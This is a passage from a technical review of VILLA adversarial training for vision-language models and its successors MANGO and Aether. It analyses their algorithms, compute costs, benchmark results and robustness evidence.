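- **Lines 10 and 11** update the image perturbation. The algorithm takes the gradient $g_v$ of the cross-entropy plus the KL divergence with respect to $\delta_v$, and then computes $\delta_{v,t}=\Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert_F\le\epsilon}\big(\delta_{v,t-1}+\alpha\,g_v/\lVert g_v\rVert_F\big)$.
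- **Lines 12 and 13** do the same for the word perturbation, with the image features clean.
- **Line 15** updates the weights once, after all $K$ steps, by subtracting the accumulated gradient times the learning rate.

The update in line 11 is the PGD step that FreeLB uses, with the same projection. Because the update divides the gradient by its norm, every step has length $\alpha$ before projection, whether the loss is steep or nearly flat.

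The random start also gives the KL term a nonzero gradient at the first step, as the tiny random vector does in virtual adversarial training.

Suppose that dropout switches off the same activations in all $K$ steps, as in FreeLB. The clean loss then contributes the same gradient each time, and the total that reaches line 15 is

$$g_K=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{std}+\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta\Big[L_{v,t}+L_{w,t}+\lambda\big(D_{v,t}+D_{w,t}\big)\Big]$$

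where $L_{v,t}$ and $D_{v,t}$ are the cross-entropy and the KL divergence with the image perturbation of step $t$, and $L_{w,t}$ and $D_{w,t}$ are the same for the words. Every update therefore contains the full clean gradient and an average over $K$ perturbations of increasing strength. With $K=3$, those are the random start and the results of one and two uphill steps. As in FreeLB, the last uphill step never reaches the weights.

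The printed algorithm departs from the printed objective in a few places:

- Line 7 leaves out the weight of the KL term. This is probably a slip, since Gan and colleagues report weights of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 for their experiments, and the two versions agree only at 1.0.
- The objective has four separate inner maxima, one for each modality in each of its two adversarial parts. The algorithm keeps only two perturbations and moves each uphill on the sum of cross-entropy and KL divergence. One perturbation usually can't be the worst case for both, so the algorithm trains against something a little milder than the formula describes.
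- Where the paper first introduces the PGD step, the gradient comes from the cross-entropy alone. In lines 10 and 12 it includes the KL divergence.

None of this changes the basic method, but reimplementing VILLA from the formula will produce a slightly different model than following the algorithm.

### Two stages of adversarial training

Earlier work on text, including FreeLB, had mostly added perturbations during finetuning, but VILLA also adds them during pretraining. The same algorithm works for both stages because only the target $y$ changes. Gan and colleagues applied adversarial pretraining to masked language modeling and image-text matching, but not to masked region modeling.

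Gan and colleagues use adversarial training in both pretraining and finetuning because, they argue, the two stages need the same skills. A model has to find the dog in the picture both to fill in the missing word in "A [blank] lying on the grass next to a frisbee" and to answer whether there is a dog. If adversarial pretraining makes that skill generalize better, the improvement should carry over to every later task, and adversarial finetuning can then add improvements specific to each one. They present this as a hypothesis, which they tested by removing adversarial training from each stage in turn.

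They pretrained on the same four image-caption datasets as UNITER and kept the total number of weight updates the same:

| Model | Updates in the original UNITER | Standard updates in VILLA | Adversarial updates in VILLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (12 layers) | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Large (24 layers) | 500,000 | 425,000 | 75,000 |

The large model got fewer adversarial updates to save time, so adversarial training made up only 15% of its pretraining, compared with half of the base model's. Any difference in how much the two models gained could come from the schedule as well as their size.

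Chen and colleagues had found that UNITER did better on VCR after a second round of pretraining on the benchmark's own training data. Gan and colleagues made this round adversarial and ran it for 60,000 updates. For LXMERT, they skipped adversarial pretraining because of the compute it required and used only adversarial finetuning.

### The hyperparameters

In the supplement, Gan and colleagues say that VILLA has only three new hyperparameters: the number of steps $K$, the step size $\alpha$, which they call the adversarial learning rate, and the weight $\lambda$ of the KL term. They set $K$ to 3 everywhere and mostly took the remaining settings from UNITER. The other two they chose for each task and model size:

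| Task | Base: step size, KL weight, updates | Large: step size, KL weight, updates |
|---|---|---|
| VQA (questions about images) | 0.001, 1.5, 6,000 | 0.001, 1.5, 5,000 |
| VCR (commonsense questions) | 0.01, 1.5, 8,000 | 0.1, 1.0, 10,000 |
| NLVR² (statements about image pairs) | 0.0005, 1.5, 3,000 | 0.01, 1.5, 5,000 |
| SNLI-VE (does the image support the sentence?) | 0.003, 2.0, 5,000 | 0.001, 1.5, 4,000 |
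| RefCOCO+ (finding a described object) | 0.002, 1.0, 8,000 | 0.001, 1.5, 8,000 |
| RefCOCO (same) | 0.005, 2.0, 8,000 | 0.001, 1.5, 10,000 |
| RefCOCOg (same) | 0.002, 1.0, 12,000 | 0.001, 1.0, 8,000 |
| Flickr30k (matching images and captions) | 0.01, 1.0, 5,000 | 0.01, 1.0, 5,000 |

The largest step size is 200 times the smallest. The large model's step is 20 times the base model's on NLVR² but a fifth of it on RefCOCO, so no simple rule connects step size to model size. These look like values found by trial. That gives VILLA some per-task tuning that plain UNITER doesn't have, and part of a small gain could come from it.

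The list omits the radius $\epsilon$, which matters for knowing what the training protects against. The step size still limits how far the search can go. On VQA, the last perturbation that affects the weights is at most two steps, or 0.002, from the random start. Spread evenly over 73,728 numbers, that is less than a hundred-thousandth per number.

The size of the random start depends on $\epsilon$, so it could make up almost any share of the perturbation. If $\epsilon$ were 0.2, the radius FreeLB used on MNLI, the random start would be about 0.115 long, more than fifty times the distance the gradient steps cover. The perturbation would then be mostly noise with a small adversarial correction. If $\epsilon$ were 0.002, the gradient steps would make up most of the perturbation. Even a small adversarial correction might matter, since random noise raises the loss so little, but training would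 be quite different in the two cases.

### What it costs

Gan and colleagues state that VILLA requires $K$ times as much computation as UNITER. If that applies to each adversarial update, one such update with $K=3$ takes as much computation as three standard ones. The base model's 100,000 standard and 100,000 adversarial updates would then require as much computation as 400,000 standard updates, twice the 200,000 of the original UNITER. For the large model, the total would be equivalent to 650,000 standard updates, 1.3 times the original 500,000.

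The algorithm as printed needs more computation than that. Each of the $K$ steps requires one pass on the clean input, one with the image perturbation and one with the word perturbation. That makes nine forward and backward passes per update, which would bring the base model to 1,000,000 step-equivalents and the large one to 1,100,000. An implementation that ran the clean pass only once per batch would need seven. The paper's figure of $K$ fits a single pass per step, and Gan and colleagues don't explain the difference, so 400,000 and 650,000 are best read as lower estimates.

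A NeurIPS reviewer objected that VILLA, by continuing from UNITER's checkpoints, would get more optimization steps than its baseline. The schedule addresses this by giving both models the same number of weight updates. But it does not equalize computation, and Gan and colleagues report no UNITER model trained for 400,000 standard updates. Ordinary training with the same amount of computation might therefore produce some of VILLA's gain, though a model that has begun to overfit would not benefit much from longer training.

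Finetuning takes little compute in comparison. On VQA, the base model's 6,000 adversarial updates take as much compute as 18,000 standard ones. VCR is the exception because its 60,000 extra pretraining updates are equivalent to 180,000 standard ones, nearly as many as in the base UNITER's entire pretraining.

Gan and colleagues also tried adversarial pretraining from the first step, for all 200,000 updates of the base model. By the same calculation, this takes 600,000 step-equivalents. Followed by adversarial finetuning, it raised the VQA score only from 73.59 to 73.69. They called the result preliminary and named faster adversarial training as their next goal. Later that year, in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, Li, Gan and Liu (2020) described PGD-based training as time-consuming and replaced the repeated gradient steps with a small network that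 generates the perturbations.

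## 2020: What VILLA improved, and the evidence that it regularizes

Gan and colleagues tested VILLA on six kinds of task and reported the best published score on each as of 2020. These results now matter mainly as evidence of how adversarial training affects the model. The table gives test scores in percent for both model sizes.

| Task | UNITER base | VILLA base | UNITER large | VILLA large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
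| VQA (questions about images) | 72.91 | 73.67 | 74.02 | 74.87 |
| VCR (right answer and right reason) | 58.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| NLVR² (statements about image pairs) | 77.85 | 79.30 | 79.98 | 81.47 |
| SNLI-VE (does the image support the sentence?) | 78.28 | 79.03 | 79.38 | 80.02 |
| Flickr30k (right image ranked first) | 72.52 | 74.74 | 75.56 | 76.26 |
| Flickr30k (right caption ranked first) | 85.90 | 86.60 | 87.30 | 87.90 |
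| RefCOCO (finding a described object, test set A) | 86.48 | 87.40 | 87.04 | 87.48 |
| RefCOCO+ (same, test set A) | 81.30 | 81.65 | 81.45 | 81.54 |
| RefCOCOg (same) | 74.51 | 75.93 | 75.77 | 76.71 |

VILLA improved results most on VCR, where a model gets credit only if it picks both the right answer and the right reason for it. Gan and colleagues suspect that more complex tasks benefit more from the perturbations. On VQA, the base model gained 0.40 points on yes/no questions, 1.19 on questions with a number as the answer, and 1.09 on the rest.

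Scores on RefCOCO+ barely changed. The paper reports an average gain of 0.99 points for the base model across the three object-finding datasets, but the unweighted average gain over the 16 scores it lists is 0.79. VILLA scored lower than UNITER in four of the paper's more than 60 comparisons, never by more than half a point.

### Pretraining or finetuning

Gan and colleagues removed adversarial training from one stage at a time to see where the gains came from. For the base model, they report an average over 11 scores, which counts VCR and image retrieval three times each. The other two columns average only the VQA score and the three VCR scores, the four they also reported for the large model.

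| Adversarial training in | Base, 11 scores | Base, VQA and VCR | Large, VQA and VCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | +0.51 | +0.37 | +0.48 |
| Finetuning only | +0.82 | +1.17 | +1.21 |
| Both | +1.15 | +1.62 | +1.90 |

The last column differs from the supplement, where Gan and colleagues report gains of 1.48 for pretraining and 2.21 for finetuning. Both figures are one point too high because they listed the large UNITER's average as 72.32, when its four scores average 73.32.

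Most of the improvement comes from adversarial finetuning, which takes a small part of the computation. Adding adversarial pretraining raised the 11-score average by another 0.33 points but at least doubled the computation needed to pretrain the base model. A team with limited compute would do better to perturb only during finetuning.

Gan and colleagues also took checkpoints from the middle of pretraining and finetuned each on VQA without adversarial training. The adversarially pretrained model began to outperform the one with standard pretraining once the perturbations started at update 100,000, and its lead grew until pretraining ended. This supports their hypothesis that the benefit carries over from pretraining to later tasks, but part of the lead may come from the extra computation in each adversarial update.

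### FreeLB and LXMERT

To see whether VILLA's additions to FreeLB mattered, Gan and colleagues finetuned UNITER with each method, starting from ordinary pretraining.

| Finetuning | VQA, base | VCR, base | VQA, large | VCR, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.70 | 57.31 | 73.82 | 62.15 |
| FreeLB | 72.82 | 58.73 | 73.87 | 63.24 |
| VILLA | 73.29 | 59.30 | 74.32 | 63.99 |

FreeLB alone achieved 71% of VILLA's gain on VCR with the base model and 59% with the large one. On VQA it produced almost no gain. VILLA's advantage over FreeLB could come from the KL term, the added clean loss or both.

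VILLA also helped the two-stream LXMERT, so the effect doesn't depend on UNITER's single-stream design. With adversarial finetuning only, LXMERT's test score rose from 72.52 to 73.18 on VQA, from 60.28 to 61.12 on GQA (another question-answering benchmark) and from 74.75 to 75.73 on NLVR². The average gain over development and test scores was 0.88 points.

### Signs of regularization

A regularizer makes the training data harder to fit and improves performance on unseen data. Gan and colleagues found that adversarial finetuning had this effect on LXMERT, lowering training accuracy and raising validation accuracy on both VQA and GQA. They cite this as a clear demonstration that VILLA prevents overfitting.

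The rise in validation accuracy is more informative than the fall in training accuracy. Adversarial training on pixels also makes the training data harder to fit, but it usually lowers accuracy on unseen images too. The fall in training accuracy is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether it was measured on clean or perturbed embeddings. If it was measured on perturbed embeddings, the perturbations themselves would account for some of the fall.

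UNITER's learning curves also fit this explanation. Early in finetuning on VQA, ordinary training was ahead. VILLA caught up within a few hundred steps and then stayed ahead, as one would expect if it helps mainly by limiting overfitting late in training.

These results don't show that the search for a worst-case perturbation is necessary, because Gan and colleagues compared VILLA with ordinary training and FreeLB, but not with stronger dropout or random noise of the same size. In the SMART experiments on a small text dataset, a penalty with no perturbation worked as well as the adversarial one.

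### Perturbing only the image or only the text

Perturbing only one modality gave nearly the whole gain from perturbing both. On VQA, the base UNITER scored 72.70 with ordinary training, 73.50 when Gan and colleagues perturbed only the region features or only the word embeddings, and 73.59 when they perturbed both in separate passes. If the image and text perturbations had improved the model in different ways, their gains might have added up to about 1.6 points, but the total gain was 0.89.

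The large model is a partial exception on VCR. It scored 64.51 with image perturbations, 64.63 with text perturbations and 65.18 with both, so the second modality added at least half a point. Gan and colleagues had expected perturbing both to help more than perturbing one, because this would make the perturbations more varied.

The result is easy to explain if the perturbations act as a general regularizer. Image and text perturbations pass through the same transformer layers, and both discourage the model from relying on fine details of its input, so it hardly matters for clean accuracy which one is used. Perturbing only one modality would also save about a third of the computation.

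Perturbing only one modality may not be enough to defend a model against attacks. A model trained only on perturbed word embeddings gets no training on altered region features, and nothing in its objective limits how much its answer changes when an attacker alters the image. Some robustness might carry over through the shared layers, but the VILLA paper doesn't test this by perturbing one modality in training and attacking the other.

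### One run per setting

Gan and colleagues don't report repeated runs or error bars, but differences between their scores for the same setting give some indication of the noise. The base model with adversarial finetuning only scores 59.08 on VCR in one table and 59.30 in another. For the large model on VQA, the same setting appears as 74.48 in the supplement and 74.32 in the main paper. Their rerun of the base UNITER scored 57.31 on VCR, compared with 57.76 in their main results table.

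Differences of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little, including the 0.09 between perturbing one modality and perturbing both on VQA. The VCR gains of about two points are much larger. The VQA gains of 0.8 are probably real for these particular models. But the many small improvements across tasks aren't independent evidence, because the models of each size presumably all start from the same pretrained checkpoint, and a lucky pretraining run would raise all their scores.

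An independent test found no improvement from VILLA. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), Sheng, Singh and colleagues finetuned a range of models with three random seeds each and averaged their results on the ordinary VQA benchmark and on AdVQA, a new set of 28,522 questions. Crowd workers wrote the AdVQA questions about images, trying to make a leading model answer incorrectly. Other workers then confirmed the model's errors and supplied correct answers.

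| Model | VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| UNITER base | 71.87 | 25.16 |
| VILLA base | 70.94 | 25.14 |
| UNITER large | 73.57 | 26.94 |
| VILLA large | 72.29 | 25.79 |

VILLA scored 0.93 and 1.28 points lower than UNITER on ordinary VQA questions. Both gaps are larger than the improvement over UNITER that Gan and colleagues had reported. On AdVQA, VILLA scored below 27.39, the score a program gets by always giving the most common answer for each question type. Humans scored 91.18.

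Differences from the original setup could explain part of this. Sheng and colleagues downloaded the pretrained weights, used the original developers' hyperparameters, and chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on AdVQA instead of VQA. They don't say whether VILLA's finetuning included perturbations. If it didn't, they tested only adversarial pretraining, which had raised the base model's VQA score by 0.33 points in the original experiments. Their result doesn't refute the reported gains, but it suggests that an improvement of under a point on VQA may disappear when the training pipeline changes.

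Sheng and colleagues considered VILLA's AdVQA score surprisingly poor. They suggested that VILLA might still be more robust to "statistically-generated adversarial examples", meaning perturbations that an algorithm computes, but they didn't test this. AdVQA shows how a model copes with unusually hard questions. It isn't an attack on VILLA, since crowd workers wrote the questions to fool a different model.

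### What changed inside the model

Gan and colleagues tested whether adversarial training changed how the pretrained model connects words with image regions. They used captions whose phrases annotators had linked to regions of the picture. For each of the base model's 144 attention heads (the separate units that compute attention weights), they recorded the highest weight between a region and any word of its phrase. They did the same for pairs of regions with a known relation, such as "wearing" or "holding".

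VILLA had higher attention weights than UNITER in all ten categories examined, averaging 0.223 against 0.195. The largest increase was for the relation "on", from 0.154 to 0.201, and the smallest was for vehicles, from 0.194 to 0.202. The models had not yet been finetuned, so the difference can't come from less overfitting to a labeled task. Adversarial pretraining seems to have changed how the model relates the parts of its input.

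It is unclear how much this contributes to accuracy, because a larger attention weight doesn't prove that the model uses the connection, and the comparison covers only one model of each kind. The comparison also doesn't show whether an attacker could redirect that attention with a small change to the image.

### Rephrased questions as a proxy for robustness

The only robustness test in the VILLA paper (Gan et al.) uses VQA-Rephrasings, which a NeurIPS reviewer had suggested. The reviewer also asked how VILLA performs when an attacker perturbs pixels or changes words, but the published version includes no such test.

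Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, built the dataset from 40,504 VQA validation questions. People wrote three rephrasings of each question that kept the answer the same, and other people checked them. For a fair comparison, Gan and colleagues retrained both UNITER and VILLA on the VQA training set alone.

| Model | Original questions | Rephrased questions | Drop |
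|---|---|---|---|
| BAN (a 2018 model) | 64.97 | 55.87 | 9.10 |
| BAN with cycle-consistency training | 65.87 | 56.59 | 9.28 |
| UNITER base | 70.35 | 64.56 | 5.79 |
| VILLA base | 71.27 | 65.35 | 5.92 |

VILLA beats UNITER by 0.92 points on the original questions and by 0.79 on the rephrased ones, so rephrasing lowers its accuracy slightly more than UNITER's, by 0.13 points. If training on perturbed word embeddings had made the model less sensitive to wording, the drop should have shrunk. UNITER, which has no adversarial training, has a far smaller drop than BAN, so moving from older models to large pretrained ones helped with rephrased questions much more than the perturbations did.

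The drop in accuracy can miss some kinds of improvement, however. Shah and colleagues also defined a consensus score, $CS(k)$, which is the share of all $k$-question subsets of the original question and its three rephrasings in which the model answers every question correctly. If a model gets three of the four versions right, $CS(1)$ is 3/4. Three of the six pairs contain only correct answers, so $CS(2)$ is 1/2. One of the four triples does, so $CS(3)$ is 1/4, and $CS(4)$ is zero because the model missed one version.

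A model's consensus score can improve even when its drop in accuracy does not shrink. Shah and colleagues found this when they trained BAN for cycle consistency, which teaches the model to generate a rephrased question from its own answer and then to answer that question the same way. BAN's $CS(4)$ rose from 39.87 to 48.18, while its drop in accuracy grew from 9.10 to 9.28. Gan and colleagues report no consensus scores, so VILLA could have become more consistent without this appearing in their table.

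Even a high consensus score would be weak evidence of adversarial robustness, because the people who wrote the rephrasings weren't trying to fool a model. An attacker would search for wording that makes the model fail.

### Why the paper has no attacks

Gan and colleagues acknowledge that testing adversarial robustness would require attacking the models, and they call attacks on vision-language models "largely unexplored in the literature". They say it is hard to send gradients back through the image network and to write misleading text that still fits the picture. They describe VQA-Rephrasings as a proxy and leave attacks to future work.

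These obstacles apply to attacks on pixels and words, but neither would have prevented a stronger attack on the embeddings, because VILLA's training loop already computes the gradients for one. Zhu and colleagues had run such an attack, with 2,000 steps, on their text models a year earlier. A similar test on VILLA would have shown whether it resists larger versions of the perturbations it trained on, though not whether it resists attacks on pixels.

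Later descriptions of VILLA sometimes go further than the original paper. In their 2022 survey, Nguyen and colleagues list it under "Adversarial Defense" and present it as a way to help pretrained models resist adversarial inputs. They may have classified it this way because its objective keeps predictions stable under small embedding perturbations, but the paper's experiments do not show VILLA defending against an attack.

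Researchers have since studied attacks on vision-language models. *VLATTACK* (2023) combined pixel and word perturbations to change models' answers on visual question answering, visual entailment and referring expressions, all kinds of task on which Gan and colleagues had tested VILLA. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked newer vision-language models with full access to their weights, changing each color value by at most 4 out of 255. In 38% of cases, the model named an object the attackers had chosen, confirmed that it was in the image and denied that the real object was there.

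## 2020–2026: Learned and random noise in place of gradient steps

Gan and colleagues never compared VILLA with random noise of the same length, so it is unclear whether its gains came from searching for the worst direction. If any noise of a suitable size works as well, the training is a kind of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) that takes little compute. There would then be less reason to expect it to protect against an attacker, who does search for the worst direction. Since 2020, researchers have tried replacing VILLA's gradient steps with a learned noise generator and with plain random noise.

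### A small network that makes the noise

Li and colleagues proposed the learned generator and named it MANGO, for Multimodal Adversarial Noise GeneratOr. It is a network of a few linear layers with nonlinear functions between them. It receives a vector $a$ of Gaussian random numbers and turns it into a perturbation, which MANGO rescales to length 1 and adds to the region features. A second generator does the same for the word embeddings. The generators learn to raise the loss while the backbone (UNITER itself) learns to lower it. For the image side, with the notation used above for VILLA, the objective is

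$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(v,w),y\big)+L\big(f_\theta(v+\delta,w),y\big)+\lambda L_{kl}\big(f_\theta(v+\delta,w),f_\theta(v,w)\big)\Big],\qquad \delta=\frac{g_\phi(a)}{\lVert g_\phi(a)\rVert_2}$$

The three terms are the same as VILLA's. Only the source of $\delta$ is different, and finetuning runs as follows:

1. At every step, the generators produce fresh noise and the backbone trains on clean and perturbed embeddings.
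2. The gradients for the generators accumulate, and MANGO updates the generators once every 20 or 40 backbone steps.
3. Every 400 or 800 steps, depending on the benchmark, MANGO discards the generators and trains new ones from scratch against the current backbone.

The third step is there because a light network easily gets stuck when it competes with a much larger one. Without it, the score on VQA-LOL, a benchmark of logically combined questions, fell from 56.61 to 54.57.

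The generator never receives the image or the question. It can learn which kinds of noise hurt the model on average, but it can't fit the noise to one example, as PGD does. For perturbations of the same maximum length, this makes it the weaker adversary:

$$\max_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(v+\delta_\phi)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le1}L(v+\delta)\Big]$$

The right side is the average of each example's worst case. Li and colleagues call MANGO's perturbations "global" and VILLA's "local", and suspect that global ones generalize better to shifted data. MANGO is also faster, taking 1.44 seconds per training step compared with 1.92 for VILLA.

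VILLA and MANGO score nearly the same on ordinary questions, even though MANGO's adversary is weaker. When Gan and colleagues used VILLA's perturbations only in finetuning, UNITER scored 73.29 (base) and 74.32 (large) on VQA. With MANGO, the same pretrained models scored 73.24 and 74.26. This suggests that ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on finding the worst perturbation for each input, although MANGO's scores also include the effect of random masking.

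Masking sets some region features to zero and inserts mask tokens, the placeholders that hide words during pretraining, at random positions in the question. Li and colleagues added masking because their test data differ from the training data in the number of words and visible regions, and noise doesn't change either number.

### Nine benchmarks and one meaning of "robustness"

Li and colleagues tested UNITER, VILLA and MANGO on nine question-answering benchmarks that differ from the training data. They say in a footnote that their "robustness" means what adversarial machine learning would call generalization to challenging datasets, and that they don't focus on adversarial robustness because no adversarial benchmark existed. In the table, higher is better except for the two benchmarks with edited images. MANGO's columns start from ordinarily pretrained UNITER, while VILLA's include adversarial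 pretraining.

| Benchmark | UNITER base | VILLA base | MANGO base | UNITER large | VILLA large | MANGO large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Rephrasings (reworded questions) | 64.56 | 65.35 | 65.80 | 67.64 | 68.16 | 68.33 |
| VQA-LOL Compose (yes/no questions joined by logic) | 54.54 | 54.90 | 56.22 | 58.60 | 58.66 | 59.45 |
| VQA-LOL Supplement (same, with questions from captions and object labels) | 50.00 | 56.17 | 56.49 | 55.95 | 58.29 | 60.50 |
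| VQA-Introspect (main question and sub-question both right) | 56.80 | 58.29 | 58.33 | 57.64 | 62.00 | 62.14 |
| GQA (multi-step reasoning) | 59.99 | 60.26 | 60.65 | 60.30 | 61.38 | 61.10 |
| IV-VQA (irrelevant object erased; % of answers that change) | 8.47 | 7.07 | 7.32 | 8.20 | 6.70 | 6.69 |
| CV-VQA (one counted object erased; % of inconsistent answers) | 40.67 | 38.28 | 38.11 | 36.66 | 37.55 | 35.52 |
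| VQA-CP v2 (answer frequencies differ from training) | 46.93 | 46.39 | 47.52 | 50.98 | 49.10 | 52.76 |
| GQA-OOD (same, built from GQA) | 53.43 | 54.11 | 55.15 | 53.65 | 55.26 | 56.40 |
| VQA (ordinary) | 72.70 | 73.59 | 73.24 | 73.82 | 74.69 | 74.26 |

MANGO beat UNITER in every comparison. VILLA beat UNITER on eight of the nine shifted benchmarks with the base model and on seven with the large one, so most of VILLA's benefit extends beyond data that look like the training set. Some of these gains are large only because UNITER scored so low, as on VQA-LOL Supplement, where its 50.00 is what guessing achieves on yes/no questions.

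These experiments also include the consensus scores that the VILLA paper lacked. On VQA-Rephrasings, the base UNITER answered all four versions of a question correctly 56.31% of the time, VILLA 57.93% and MANGO 58.95%. VILLA's gain of 1.62 points over UNITER is twice its gain in accuracy on the rephrased questions, so it became somewhat more consistent across wordings.

IV-VQA comes closest to a test of changed images. An image-editing network erases an object that the question doesn't concern, and the score is how often the model's answer changes. The dataset's creators chose the objects by fixed rules, without trying to fool any model. VILLA and MANGO changed their answers less often than the base UNITER, but they were no more accurate on these images, at 82.87% and 82.69% against UNITER's 83.35%. Some of the answers that became more stable were wrong.

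VILLA's clearest failure is on VQA-CP v2, a new split of the VQA questions in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. A model that learns to guess the usual answer for each type does badly on the test. VILLA scored 0.54 points below UNITER with the base model and 1.88 points below with the large one.

Li and colleagues suggest that VILLA's local perturbations regularize too weakly for this dataset. That would better explain the lack of a gain than a loss. Small perturbations may also leave the shortcut intact. If "yellow" is the usual answer to one type of question in the training data, it remains the usual answer even when training adds noise to a banana's embedding. Regularization of this kind discourages memorizing single examples, but it may not remove a shortcut that holds across the whole training set. The GQA-OOD results complicate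 this explanation, because the base VILLA gained 1.41 points on questions with rare answers and only 0.23 on those with common ones.

VILLA's drop on VQA-CP v2 seems to come from the finetuning stage, since adversarial pretraining did little harm there. Li and colleagues also applied MANGO to the large model that Gan and colleagues had pretrained adversarially, and it scored 52.55, about the same as MANGO on the ordinary UNITER.

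MANGO's gain on VQA-CP v2 is uncertain for the base model. Its score of 47.52 is 0.59 points above UNITER's in the main results, but only 0.23 above the 47.29 that the ablation study lists for the same baseline. The large model's gain of 1.78 points is more convincing. However, Li and colleagues used special settings for this dataset, with no KL term and the highest rate of inserted mask tokens, 60%. The dataset has no separate validation split in their setup, so they may have picked those settings by test score. MUTANT, a method that adds training examples written to counter this dataset's distribution shift, had already scored 69.52.

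### Separating Gaussian noise, adversarial noise and masking

The ablation study compares three versions of the base UNITER. The first adds Gaussian noise, the second adds the generator's adversarial noise, and the third, the full MANGO, combines the adversarial noise with masking.

| Perturbation | VQA-Rephrasings | VQA-LOL Compose | VQA-LOL Supplement | IV-VQA (lower is better) | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
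| None | 64.56 | 54.54 | 50.00 | 8.47 | 47.29 |
| Image: Gaussian | 65.17 | 54.46 | 50.68 | 8.45 | 47.29 |
| Image: adversarial | 65.42 | 54.59 | 52.54 | 7.52 | 47.38 |
| Image: adversarial + masking | 65.51 | 56.67 | 55.20 | 7.39 | 47.51 |
| Text: Gaussian | 64.73 | 53.66 | 54.59 | 8.46 | 46.59 |
| Text: adversarial | 65.36 | 54.12 | 52.95 | 7.99 | 47.09 |
| Text: adversarial + masking | 65.63 | 55.79 | 56.54 | 7.53 | 47.45 |
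| Both: adversarial + masking | 65.80 | 56.22 | 56.49 | 7.32 | 47.52 |

Gaussian noise on the region features produced 71% of the gain from adversarial noise on VQA-Rephrasings and almost none of it on IV-VQA. Gaussian noise on the word embeddings lowered two scores and raised VQA-LOL Supplement by 4.59 points. In that last case, Gaussian noise scored 54.59 and adversarial noise 52.95, although Li and colleagues describe adversarial noise as better in every case.

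The comparison is unfair because the Gaussian noise was much larger than MANGO's. It had a standard deviation of 0.5 for each of the 2,048 numbers in a region feature, so the noise on one region had a length of about 23. MANGO's noise has length 1. Even if that limit applies to each region separately, the Gaussian noise was about 23 times as long, though Li and colleagues added it to only half of the training examples. This Gaussian noise did worse than the generator, but they report no smaller setting, so the experiment doesn't show whether random noise of length 1 would also do worse.

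On VQA-LOL Compose, adversarial noise on the image side raised the score by 0.05 points, and masking added another 2.08. On VQA-Rephrasings and IV-VQA, the noise produced nearly all of the improvement. Masking probably helped on VQA-LOL because the inserted mask tokens lengthen the training questions, which average 6.2 words, and so prepare the model for test questions that average 12 to 15. The researchers already knew about this difference in length.

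However, masking alone doesn't explain the VQA-LOL result either. MANGO scored 56.61 overall on VQA-LOL with its full generator, but 53.14 with a generator reduced to one linear layer, which can only produce Gaussian noise with a learned mean and covariance. Both versions used masking. Adding masking to VILLA raised its VQA-LOL score only from about 55.5 to 55.96. The study has no run with masking but no noise, which would have shown how much of MANGO's gain depends on an adversary.

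### Aether: random noise in an image encoder

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders*, dropped the adversary altogether. Their method, Aether, adds random noise inside a vision transformer, the type of image encoder that largely replaced object detectors. Such an encoder cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into an embedding with a linear map, and adds a vector for the patch's position. Aether then mixes in the noise:

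$$\tilde Z=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,Z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

Here $Z$ contains the embeddings of all patches, and $\bar\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the noise. With $\bar\alpha=0.99$, for example, the formula multiplies each embedding by 0.995 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Choi and colleagues took the formula from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. Shrinking the embeddings while adding noise keeps the overall variance constant if the embeddings have a variance near 1. The method needs one extra line of code and no extra gradient computation. It adds the noise after the position vectors, so it perturbs those too, which VILLA doesn't.

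A pilot study compared noise on the embeddings with noise on the pixels. It measured accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CUB, a set of bird photographs sorted by species.

| Noise added to | Anisotropy | CUB accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 8.4 | 79.33% | 80.17% |
| Embeddings | 1.15 | 80.89% | 82.25% |

Anisotropy is the variance of the noise in its strongest direction divided by the variance in its weakest, measured in embedding space. The patch map $P$ is linear, so pixel noise with covariance $\sigma^2 I$ has covariance $\sigma^2PP^\top$ in embedding space, where it is stronger in the directions $P$ stretches and weaker in those it shrinks. Noise added directly to the embeddings is almost equally strong in all directions.

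Choi and colleagues argue that evenly spread noise regularizes better and that uneven noise especially damages fine details. They say this is why the gap is larger on CUB than on ImageNet, but their table shows a gap of 1.56 points on CUB and 2.08 on ImageNet. The result for pixels also depends on the noise strength, which the main paper doesn't report for either kind of noise. The same network with standard augmentation and no noise reached 81.17% on ImageNet, so the pixel noise apparently lowered accuracy, though weaker noise might not have.

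Adversarial training also weakens the case for even noise. For any one input, PGD puts the whole perturbation in a single direction, which is as uneven as possible, yet VILLA also raised clean accuracy. The models and tasks differ, but noise evidently doesn't have to be evenly spread to regularize.

The gains for vision-language encoders are smaller than the pilot suggests. Choi and colleagues took image encoders that their developers had pretrained on images with text and finetuned them to classify ImageNet photographs:

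- CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, rose from 83.05% to 84.37%. Standard augmentation alone had already brought it to 84.10%, so only 0.27 points of the listed 1.32 belong to Aether.
- SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of the same family, rose from 73.64% to 73.79%, a difference that could be chance.
- AIMv2, which learned by predicting image patches and text in sequence, rose from 86.22% to 87.01%.

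ImageNet classification involves no question or caption. The only test with text was COCO retrieval with CLIP, where Aether raised the share of images matched to the right caption from 52.1% to 53.4% and the share of captions matched to the right image from 32.9% to 33.6%.

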